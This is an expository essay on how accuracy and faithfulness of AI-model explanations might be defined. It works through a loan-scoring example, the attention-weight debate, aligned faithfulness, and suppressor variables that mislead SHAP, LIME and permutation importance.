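# What "accurate and trustworthy" means for explanations of AI models

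## What is being asked of an explanation?

An explanation of an AI model is information about why the model produced an output. It may be a set of scores, a rule, a changed input, a map of the model's internal parts or a passage of text. Laws, technical standards and research papers commonly require explanations to be accurate and trustworthy, but there is no agreed criterion for either property. A criterion here is a rule precise enough that two people who apply it to the same model and explanation must reach the same verdict.

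AI models need explaining because of how developers build them. A trained model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as an estimated probability that the applicant will default. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the function's internal numbers, often many millions of them, by adjusting them until the outputs fit past examples. A lender can look at all of these numbers and still not know why the model refused a particular applicant.

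Some models, such as a short decision tree or a regression with a few coefficients, are simple enough to read and are their own explanation. For other models, people use post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after training. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that many of these procedures need no knowledge of the model's internals and work by feeding it chosen inputs and recording the outputs. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models where they are feasible, but large language models have no known readable version, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available.

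### The forms an explanation takes

Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant whose file shows a short credit history, high utilisation (most of the available credit is in use), a delinquency (an overdue debt) and several recent inquiries from other lenders. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its importance to the output. LIME, a widely used attribution method, runs the model on inputs close to the applicant's, fits a simple model to the outputs and takes the numbers from that simple model. SHAP, another common method, treats the features as players in a cooperative game, with the model's output as the payoff, and computes each player's share.

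A rationale names the features that mattered, such as the delinquency and the inquiries, without giving them numbers. People often make one by keeping only the features with the highest scores in an attribution (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had no delinquency and no recent inquiries. There are usually many such changes, some very different from each other, and the applicant often hears of only one.

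A surrogate is a second, simpler model, such as a small decision tree, trained to reproduce the original model's outputs. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) keeps the word "explanation" in quotation marks, partly because surrogates may not explain anything in the scientific sense. A language model can also write out reasons for the answer it has just given. Other methods trace an output back to particular training examples or to components inside the network.

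It is easier to say what would make some of these explanations wrong than others. The counterfactual above is wrong if the model still refuses the loan when given the changed file, which anyone with access to the model can check. It is much less obvious what would make the number beside "utilisation" wrong.

### The wording of the requirement

A report by Phillips and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out four principles for explainable AI. The "explanation" principle requires a system to give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, and the "meaningful" principle requires that the intended audience can understand them. "Knowledge limits" restricts the system to the conditions its designers built it for and to cases in which it is confident enough of its answer. A fluent but made-up explanation could satisfy the first two principles,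 so "explanation accuracy" requires an explanation to be correct about why the system produced the output "and/or" to be one that "accurately reflects the system's process".

Read literally, that "and/or" means an explanation can satisfy the principle by being accurate about either the reason for the output or the system's process. Phillips and colleagues define the process broadly, as the system's underlying procedures, design and workflow, including its documentation and information about its data. A lender could therefore satisfy the principle by describing the process accurately (the model estimates the risk of default from the credit file, and the lender refuses anyone above a cut-off) without mentioning this applicant. Another lender could satisfy it by correctly naming the delinquency as a reason for this refusal, even while giving a false account of how the model arrived at it. Elsewhere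 in the same report, the requirement has no "and/or" and covers only the process that generates the output.

Research on the internals of neural networks makes a similar distinction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they also go through the same steps.

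The NIST text distinguishes explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the model's output is right. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, give the example of a system that reads cancer images. A saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that weighed most in the decision, may highlight the name of the hospital printed on the scan. Here the explanation is accurate but the model is faulty. Someone who sees only the map cannot know this, because a strange-looking map could also come from a sound model and a bad explanation method. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, note that people cannot reliably tell these cases apart by looking.

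*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by NIST, also allows for different levels of detail. A professor of neuroscience describes a finding differently to a colleague and to an undergraduate, and neither account need be false. A tornado warning that gives only "tornado" as the reason to take shelter might score badly on some measure of accuracy, but its brevity suits its purpose. The paper concludes that its accuracy principle allows flexible metrics, and that these "may not be universal or absolute". This is reasonable in a document meant as a first step towards measurement, but it means that when a lender and an auditor disagree about whether an explanation is accurate, the principle doesn't help them settle it.

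### One demand under many names

Researchers most often use "faithfulness" for the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) note in a footnote to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that others had called this "descriptive accuracy", "accountability" or "fidelity", and that some had called a faithful explanation "trustworthy". Elsewhere, "trustworthy" concerns whether people are right to rely on an explanation. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) requires related explanations from a single method to be consistent with each other before it counts them as trustworthy.

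The same word also covers different demands. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a faithful explanation as one that is truthful to how the AI gives its recommendations, and lists "soundness" as another name for this. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020), fidelity has two parts, soundness and completeness. Completeness there means that the explanation contains enough information to compute the model's output from the input. Gilpin and colleagues use "completeness" to mean the whole of faithfulness, and list accuracy as a separate property.

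Suppose the sentence "the delinquency counted against you" is true of the model. It is faithful under Liao and colleagues' definition but not under Markus and colleagues', because nobody could work out the model's output from it. The two groups disagree about the definition, not about the model or the sentence, so further experiments on either would not resolve the disagreement.

The two definitions also give no way to recognise the qualities they name. Their terms are circular, since "faithful" leads to "truthful", "truthful" to "correct", and "correct" back to "accurately reflects". Jacovi and Goldberg wrote in 2020 that the literature had no consistent, formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers have since produced many more measurements but have not agreed on a definition. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41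 groups, covering faithfulness and several other qualities. They report no consensus on which metrics are appropriate.

Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while 11% contained a formal definition of any goal of explainability. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gap is too wide to be due to the model's misreadings alone.

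The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen reported difficulty knowing how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more likely to respond. Perhaps more telling, fifteen respondents checked explanations against expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. A radiologist who applied this test to the cancer images would probably reject the map that highlighted the hospital's name, even though it correctly showed what the model was using.

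### Replacing an inexact concept with an exact one

What the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication would close this gap. In 1950 he described it as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". He called the inexact concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* article gives an easy example, the concept of a planet. Astronomers had long managed without a binding definition, until they began to find objects that might or might not qualify. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Of the nine familiar planets, only Pluto failed to meet this definition.

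Carnap wanted four things from an explicatum. It should be similar to the old concept, in that most of the old uses survive, though he allowed considerable departures, as when biologists rightly stopped counting whales as fish. It should be exact. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant above all that people can use it to state general laws or prove theorems. If several candidates do equally well on these counts, the simplest should be chosen. All four requirements are matters of degree, and before anyone applies them, someone has to use examples and informal remarks to clarify which use of the old word is at issue.

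*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) already uses similarity, exactness and fruitfulness to sort metrics of explainability. But it applies them to the information an explanation contains and treats the truthfulness of that information as a separate matter, so the concept of accuracy remains as inexact as before. To meet the similarity condition, a new criterion for accuracy would still have to reject invented reasons, and could not accept an explanation merely because the model's decision was right. To be exact, it would have to lead two people to the same verdict. To be fruitful, it would have to support general results about explanation methods or help someone find a fault in a model.

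An ordinary word may need more than one replacement. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap describes how he separated two meanings of the word. Evidence may raise the probability of a hypothesis above some threshold, or it may only make the hypothesis more probable than it was before. Carl Hempel had shown that several assumptions about confirmation that seem harmless together imply that every statement confirms every other. This absurd result came from mixing the two meanings, since some of the assumptions hold for one and some for the other. "Accurate explanation" may also mix different meanings, and the "and/or" in the NIST principle is a reason to suspect that it does.

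Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept in this way is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many philosophical problems are products of vague language, and that nothing of value is lost when they vanish. His answer is less reassuring for explanations of AI models, because an applicant who wants to know why the model refused the loan is not confused, and an exact metric can still measure something the applicant never asked about. Carnap also held that no explicatum is the single correct one, and that several can coexist for different purposes. A proposed criterion of accuracy therefore has to be exact and still be about what people wanted to know.

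### Two explanations of one refusal

A small example, whose effects come from the 2026 paper by Shanklin and colleagues, makes the difficulty concrete. Write H for a short credit history, U for high utilisation, D for the delinquency and Q for the inquiries. Each letter is 1 if the feature has the refused applicant's value and 0 if it has the value of a reference applicant whom the lender approved. The refused applicant's score, counted from the reference applicant's, is

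s = 4·H·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q

The product H·U is 1 only when both features are adverse, so a short history and high utilisation add 4 points together and nothing separately. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. With all four present, the score is 9.5. The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. A gap of 9.5 multiplies the odds by more than 13,000, which is unrealistic for lending, but the figures keep the arithmetic simple. Shanklin and colleagues give no cut-off for this case, so we assume the lender refuses anyone who scores above 5.

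| Features set to the reference applicant's value | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | Refuse |
| H | 5.5 | Refuse |
| U | 5.5 | Refuse |
| D | 6.5 | Refuse |
| Q | 7 | Refuse |
| H and U | 5.5 | Refuse |
| D and Q | 4 | Approve |

The next two attributions list their numbers in the order H, U, D, Q. The first, the split attribution, is (2, 2, 3, 2.5). It is computed by changing the reference applicant into the refused one a feature at a time, noting what each change adds, and averaging over all possible orders. Whichever of history and utilisation changes first adds nothing and the other adds 4, so each receives 2 on average. The four numbers sum to 9.5, exactly the difference between the two applicants.

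The one-at-a-time attribution is (4, 4, 3, 2.5). Each number is the drop in the refused applicant's score when one feature is restored and the others are left as they are. Restoring the history alone lowers the score from 9.5 to 5.5, and so does restoring the utilisation alone. The four drops sum to 13.5, which is 4 points more than the 9.5 to be explained.

The choice matters to the applicant because US lenders must by law state the principal reasons for a refusal. A notice with room for two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries under the split attribution, but the history and the utilisation under the one-at-a-time attribution. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the utilisation entry were a reporting error, the split version would give the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would lower the score by more than correcting either listed item. The one-at-a-time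 version can also mislead. An applicant who added up its numbers would expect an 8-point improvement from repairing both history and utilisation, enough for approval, but would get only a 4-point improvement and be refused again.

The model is fully known, and its formula fits on one line. Both attributions follow from that formula without arithmetic errors, and a lender could defend either as correctly reflecting the reason for the refusal. We still need to ask which of the two is accurate.

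## What does it mean to reflect a model's reasoning?

The most common answer is that an explanation is faithful if it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Applying this to the refused loan means comparing each attribution with what the model did. The model used the history only by multiplying it by the utilisation, and never calculated a separate contribution for it. The calculation therefore contains no value to compare with the 2 that the split attribution assigns to the history, or the 4 that the one-at-a-time attribution assigns to it.

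Researchers often cite Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) for this definition, but they also asked what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two such processes, and left both questions open. The word "true" is also unclear. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that popular explanation methods rest on different assumptions even about whether a true explanation exists apart from human understanding.

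*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that later work has mostly either kept the informal wording or replaced it with particular tests. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, tests only the written text, because a truly faithful account would have to interpret internal details such as every activation value in the model.

### Faithful and plausible

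Even this loose definition separates faithfulness from plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge wrongly believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, the mistake has legal consequences. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may therefore be the worst case, since an odd-looking one would at least make the judge suspicious. Plausible but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to write convincing ones whether or not they match what the model did.

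For this reason, the two researchers say tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement of an explanation's quality. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject comparisons with answers that people have marked as correct, because those answers reflect what a model ought to do, whereas a faithful explanation of a bad decision should show the bad reasoning.

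This argument applies to opinions about explanations, but people can know how a model works in other ways. Researchers sometimes plant a mechanism in a model, for example by adding a watermark to the training data that always appears with the same label, and then check whether the explanation points to it. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) points out that this check provides evidence only for inputs that contain the watermark. For other inputs, researchers need indirect evidence of the model's reasoning.

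### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rely on three assumptions, and they left the question of whether those assumptions hold to later work. The "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions, and a surrogate model is unfaithful if its decisions differ from the original model's. For explanations that cannot make decisions, researchers can show people the input and the explanation and ask them to predict the model's output.

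Computer science has many counterexamples to the model assumption. Euclid's algorithm, for example, finds the largest number that divides two others. One version divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder. Given 48 and 18, it gets remainders of 12, 6, and 0, so the answer is 6. Another repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger and stops at 6 after four subtractions. The two versions give the same answer for every input but take different steps.

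It is harder to say whether they are still the same algorithm. In *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich note that most mathematicians would call both "the Euclidean algorithm", while someone who has to run the program may care that subtraction is slower. They argue that no precise relation captures "the same algorithm", partly because the answer depends on the purpose and partly because small changes add up. For example, quicksort sorts a list by splitting it around a chosen element, which may be the median of three entries. Using five entries hardly seems to make a new algorithm, and neither does any later small increase. But once the median is taken over the whole list, finding it is nearly as hard as sorting. A later paper with the same title (2025) proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no relation. A distance would suit Jacovi and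 Goldberg, who think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and want to measure degrees of it.

Trained networks can also solve the same task with different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour dial. Some networks learned the Clock algorithm, which places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Others learned the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. Small changes to a network's design or starting values could determine which algorithm it learned.

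The evidence for the difference comes from the networks' output scores. If two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is near the centre, where the slices meet, so a Pizza network's scores should favour the answer less strongly. In one network, after the researchers isolated a single circle, a formula with this property accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, against about 75% for the Clock formula. A defender of the model assumption could reply that networks with different scores do not make the same predictions, even if they give the same sums. Researchers also disagree about how different the networks are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that, despite low-level differences, both kinds carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. So whether they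 share a reasoning process depends on how much detail the description includes.

The model assumption cannot settle the loan case either. Suppose a second lender looks up the 16 possible scores in a table instead of calculating them with the formula. Both of our attributions depend only on the scores, so each is the same for both lenders and passes the test. An explanation that correctly identified multiplication for one lender and table look-up for the other would fail it.

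The "prediction assumption" holds that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. In one test, researchers add a constant to every input and check whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same.

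If the refused applicant had a long credit history and the same file otherwise, the score would be 5.5 and the lender would still refuse. But utilisation would no longer matter, because H·U is 0 whatever the value of U, so a faithful explanation would have to change even though the decision did not. If 9.5 and 5.5 are not similar outputs, the assumption needs a rule for what counts as similar. The assumption also fails when two applicants' scores fall just either side of the cut-off, because the model does the same arithmetic for both and the lender makes opposite decisions.

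The "linearity assumption" is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. This assumption allows a heat map, which colours each word or feature by importance, to be faithful. To test the heat map, researchers delete the parts scored as most important and check whether the model's decision changes.

The loan model is a counterexample, because what the history adds to the score depends on the utilisation. If the model had used 2·H + 2·U instead of 4·H·U, both methods would have agreed on (2, 2, 3, 2.5). The same problem arises in language. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. Scores for single words cannot show that the match between the two supports the verdict.

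### The dispute over attention

In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output. An attention mechanism gives each word in a text a weight, with the weights summing to 1. The network then averages its internal representations of the words using these weights, and uses the average to produce its output. Many researchers had treated the weights as ready-made explanations, taking a high weight as a sign that the word was responsible for the output.

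Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions in text classification, question answering and inference. They found that the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, such as the change in output after deleting a word. They then held the rest of the network fixed and searched, one input at a time, for very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", with effectively the same prediction. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible, so highlighting either was misleading. Exceptions included patient notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, where a few strongly indicative words made it hard to change the weights without changing the output.

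In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. They objected because a network learns the components that compute its attention weights together with all its other components, so weights inserted by hand do not belong to any model. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one. A typical film review in the data has 179 words, and many different weightings of those words can produce the same single-number output.

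"Attention is not not Explanation" argues that a fair challenge to attention as an explanation requires a whole model, trained to match the original's predictions on every input while keeping its attention as different as possible. On film reviews, one such adversarial model scored 0.906 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, against 0.902 for the original, despite very different attention. The paper then tested attention weights from various models by fixing them inside a simpler network that reads each word separately. On the same reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial weights. The original weights therefore carried useful information about the words, although on one of the four datasets, about anaemia, the adversarial weights did just as well.

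Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption, under which one input and one output should not have two different explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, which requires comparing two complete models. By that standard, their own adversarial models count against attention as an explanation, and they concede that this should worry anyone looking for the one true explanation. But the adversarial model may reason differently, as the Clock and Pizza networks do, in which case its different weights could be faithful to it.

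*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that both sides of the debate over attention wanted to know which input words mattered most, and it recommends using existing methods designed for that purpose instead of attention. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon. More experiments on attention would not end it, because the two sides disagree about what a result would show.

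### What people take an explanation to claim

One way to complete the definition is to ask what people will understand from an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" and show why with a type of model that many researchers considered faithful by design. In these models, a selector highlights some words in a text, and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. The highlighted words therefore seem certain to be the basis of the decision.

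The highlights need not reflect how the decision was made. The selector could reach a decision itself and signal it to the predictor through the position of the highlights, for example at the start of the text for "positive" and at the end for "negative". The researchers call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether this was possible, they trained a separate classifier on the pattern of highlights without the words. On film reviews, it correctly predicted one model's decisions 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The design doesn't prevent the predictor from using this pattern, though the result doesn't prove that it did.

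In another case, the highlight leaves out the selector's reason. A reviewer likes a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative and passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight correctly shows what the predictor received, but a reader would wrongly take it as the reason for the system's decision.

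Jacovi and Goldberg therefore separate causal attribution from social attribution. Causal attribution describes the steps that led to the decision, and an explanation is faithful if it describes them accurately. Social attribution is the intent or role that people read into those steps, such as "it summarised the text and then decided". An explanation has "aligned faithfulness" if it is faithful and the model also behaves as people take it to. To achieve this with highlights, they have the predictor decide on the full text first. The selector then picks words, and the system checks that the predictor would make the same decision from those words alone. A reader can safely take the selected words as evidence for the decision, but not as all of it.

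In the loan example, the delinquency and the inquiries score 5.5 when everything else is set to the reference applicant's values, so those two are enough for refusal. The history and the utilisation score only 4, which would mean approval. If applicants read the notice as "these two things were enough to refuse you", an accurate notice would list the delinquency and the inquiries, as the split attribution does. If they read it as "correcting one of these would lower your score most", it would list the history and the utilisation.

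*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls social attribution a "double-edged sword" because it can promote plausibility without faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue, however, that people want to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision was right. How a person interprets an explanation is separate from whether they find it convincing. For example, radiologists who see a map that highlights the hospital's name on a scan will take this to mean that the model used the name. If it did, the explanation is aligned, even if the name seems a bad reason for the decision.

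The reply works where people agree on what an explanation means. Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that people might infer from a highlight, and they think readers could reasonably infer six of them, but the list rests on their own judgement. They also accept that the expected interpretation varies with the task and the use.

### Coherence instead of correctness

Jacovi and colleagues later proposed judging an explanation by the understanding it gives the person who receives it. In their view, an explanation succeeds if that understanding is coherent, meaning that further observations of the system's behaviour do not contradict it. Correctness helps but is not necessary. People accept each other's explanations without any guarantee that they are correct, and for AI models there is often no known truth to compare an explanation with.

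A correct explanation can fail by this standard. Suppose a method correctly reports that a model internally detected whiskers in a photograph of a cat. The viewer assumes the model was responding to the cat's whiskers, but it had mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. The viewer would then not expect the model to detect whiskers in other pictures of grass. The viewer can ask about more examples and revise their understanding of the model. An applicant who repairs both credit history and utilisation, expecting to gain 8 points but gaining only 4, could do the same.

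The coherence view also gives the earlier tests a different justification. If a method explains two similar applications differently, the second explanation will contradict what a person generalised from the first, though the difference may not be evidence about the model's reasoning. The test then needs only the assumption that people expect an explanation to carry over to similar cases, which is weaker than the prediction assumption.

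Here the worry about plausibility is more serious, since a false explanation can count as a success if nobody finds a contradiction. The defence is that people must check the explanation against what the model does next, and being convincing does not help it pass. In the film example, someone who believes that "disappointed" determined the prediction can replace "Iran" with "Hawaii", see the prediction change to positive and abandon the belief. But this requires someone to try that word. Jacovi and colleagues say that an explanation is correct enough after a sufficient search for contradictions, and they leave society or regulators to decide how much searching is sufficient. Until someone sets that amount, a lender who tries ten altered files and an auditor who tries ten thousand can reach different verdicts on the same explanation.

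## Must an accurate explanation also be true of the data?

The proposals so far compare an explanation with the model, or with what people expect the model to do. But people also use explanations to learn about the world. A doctor who reads that age weighed heavily in a diagnosis will probably conclude that the disease is more common at some ages than at others. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a conclusion can be false even when the model makes no mistakes and the explanation correctly describes the model's formula.

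### A feature that only cancels noise

Their simplest example has two features, X1 and X2, and a target Y that the model should predict. X2 is independent of Y, and X1 equals Y − X2. The best model adds the two features, giving each a weight of 1, and is always right because X1 + X2 = Y. Suppose Y is 1 or −1 and X2 is 0 or 2, with all four combinations equally common.

| Y | X2 | X1 = Y − X2 | Model output, X1 + X2 |
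|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |

X2 alone doesn't help predict Y, because Y is 1 half the time whether X2 is 0 or 2. X1 alone determines Y when X1 is 1 or −3, but when X1 is −1, X2 is also needed to determine Y. X2 is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical association with the target but still helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature.

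Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Suppose healthy people have a reading of 120 at age 40 and 140 at age 70, and the disease adds 20 at either age. A reading of 140 then means that a 40-year-old is ill but a 70-year-old is healthy. A good model has to take age into account, although the disease is equally common in both age groups.

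The model's output in the table is also unrelated to X2, since it equals 1 in half the cases for either value of X2. X2 has full weight in the formula, but by itself it doesn't help predict the output. Haufe and colleagues say that such examples challenge the idea of a model "using a feature".

### The statistical association property

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed a condition that rules out explanations of this kind. If an explanation gives a feature non-zero importance, the feature must be statistically associated with the target:

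importance of Xj ≠ 0 ⇒ Xj and Y are not independent

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), the journal version of the paper by Haufe and colleagues, calls this the statistical association property. A method with this property scores only associated features as important, but it need not score all of them, because the model may have ignored some. Checking for the property can therefore show that an explanation is wrong, but not that it is right. The argument for requiring it is that people already assume such an association when they hear that a feature is important. This is plausible, but Wilming and colleagues present it as their belief and did not test it.

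Most popular methods fail. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for the scores that various methods give in a similar problem, where one feature contains the signal plus noise and the other contains only related noise. The second feature receives a non-zero score from the following methods:

- the model's own weights, LIME and SHAP;
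- integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature on the way from a reference input to the actual one;
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of a feature;
- permutation importance, which measures how much worse the predictions become when someone shuffles a feature's values between cases;
- counterfactual explanations, which change the suppressor as well as the informative feature.

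Looking only at the highest scores does not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can match or exceed the informative feature's in magnitude. If the two noises have a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the best weights are about 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor. In other settings, the suppressor's weight is more than twice as large.

In the third row of the table, SHAP attributes the model's whole output to X2, the feature that has no association with the target. For a model that adds up weighted features, SHAP as people usually run it multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's distance from its average. X1 is −1, which is its average, so it scores 0. X2 is 2, which is 1 above its average, so it scores 1.

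### Why removal tests reward the failure

If we apply the deletion test for heat maps to X2 by setting it to 0 in every row, the output equals X1. The third row then comes out as −1 instead of 1, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Under this test, the drop counts as evidence that X2's high score was justified.

Wilming and colleagues show that this happens whenever the noises in their two-feature problem are correlated. Removing the suppressor increases the model's average squared error by α²c²s², where α is the weight of the informative feature, c is the correlation between the noises and s² is the variance of the noise in the informative feature. Shuffling the suppressor's values increases the error by twice as much. With the figures above, the increases are about 0.25 and 0.51. They are zero only if c is zero, in which case the second feature doesn't help the model.

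From this point of view, the tests go wrong because they change one feature and hold the other fixed, although the two move together in the data. Changing X2 from 0 to 2 in the first row produces the pair X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, which never occurs. The model's output is then 3, a value it never gives for a real case.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) gives an even starker example in a proof. A feature X1 is independent of the target, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the model computes X1 − X2, so its output is 0 for every real case. Shuffling X1 breaks the match between the copies and raises the average squared error from 1 to 3. X1 therefore has a permutation importance of 2, even though it has no association with the target and has never made any difference to a real prediction.

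### True to the model or true to the data

Many researchers would say that none of this makes the explanations inaccurate. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a page from a research hub on causality in healthcare, says, "XAI explains the model, not the world." X2 has a weight of 1 in the model, so on this view an explanation that gave it 0 would be inaccurate, because it would leave out half of the formula.

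In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) examined this choice for Shapley values, the shares that SHAP computes. Calculating them requires deciding what the model would output if only some of the features were known. The interventional version, which they call true to the model, fills in the unknown features with values from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. The observational version, which they call true to the data, uses only values that are likely given the known features. For a patient known to be 70, it would fill in the blood pressures of 70-year-olds.

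They show the difference with survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and then asked how important body mass index was. The interventional version gave it no importance, because it was not in the model. The observational version gave it some importance, because it is correlated with features that were. This is false as a statement about the model's formula, but it could help an auditor notice that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers deliberately left out.

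Chen and colleagues then tested both versions of the Shapley value on a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by each version and set up to ten of them, in order, to the population average. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they followed the interventional ranking. However, in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change in output from setting a feature to its average, so this version was almost certain to do at least as well as the other. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

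The observational version did better on a problem from biology. The researchers took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. The model used only a few genes from each correlated group, and the observational version spread the credit to the others. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, although they consider the interventional version best for most explanations of AI models.

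Even Shapley values that are "true to the data" in this sense do not satisfy the statistical association property. In the third row of the table, knowing only X1 = −1 or only X2 = 2 leaves the expected output at 0. Knowing both raises it to 1, so each feature gets 0.5. Wilming and colleagues' general formula for the observational version also gives the suppressor a non-zero score.

### A dispute about accuracy or about use?

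Haufe and colleagues reply that people rarely want to know about the formula for its own sake. Someone using an explanation to diagnose a fault needs to know why a feature has weight. An expert who sees a high score for a feature known to be unrelated to the disease may reject a good model. In a hiring model, a weight on sex might mean that the model uses sex to predict job performance, or that it removes the effect of sex from another feature, such as a test score. An auditor would want to treat these two cases very differently, even though the weight is the same kind of number in both.

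The same problem affects scientific discovery, where a researcher may spend years studying a suppressor, believing it is linked to the disease. It also affects the choice of interventions. X1 equals Y − X2, so if X2 influences X1 in the real world, raising X2 by 2 lowers X1 by 2. Neither the model's output nor Y changes, even though the model gives X2 full weight.

Both sides agree on all the facts about this example but disagree about what it means to call X2 important. Calling it important could mean at least four things.

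| What "X2 is important" might mean | True in the example? |
|---|---|
| Changing X2 in the file, and nothing else, changes the output | Yes |
| The model predicts better with X2 than without it | Yes |
| Cases with different values of X2 tend to get different outputs | No |
| X2 on its own is a clue to Y | No |

Once someone chooses a meaning of "accurate", the dispute over accuracy disappears, leaving the question of which meaning the reader needs. Haufe and colleagues partly accept this. They say that there can be several notions of a correct explanation, and that a developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses.

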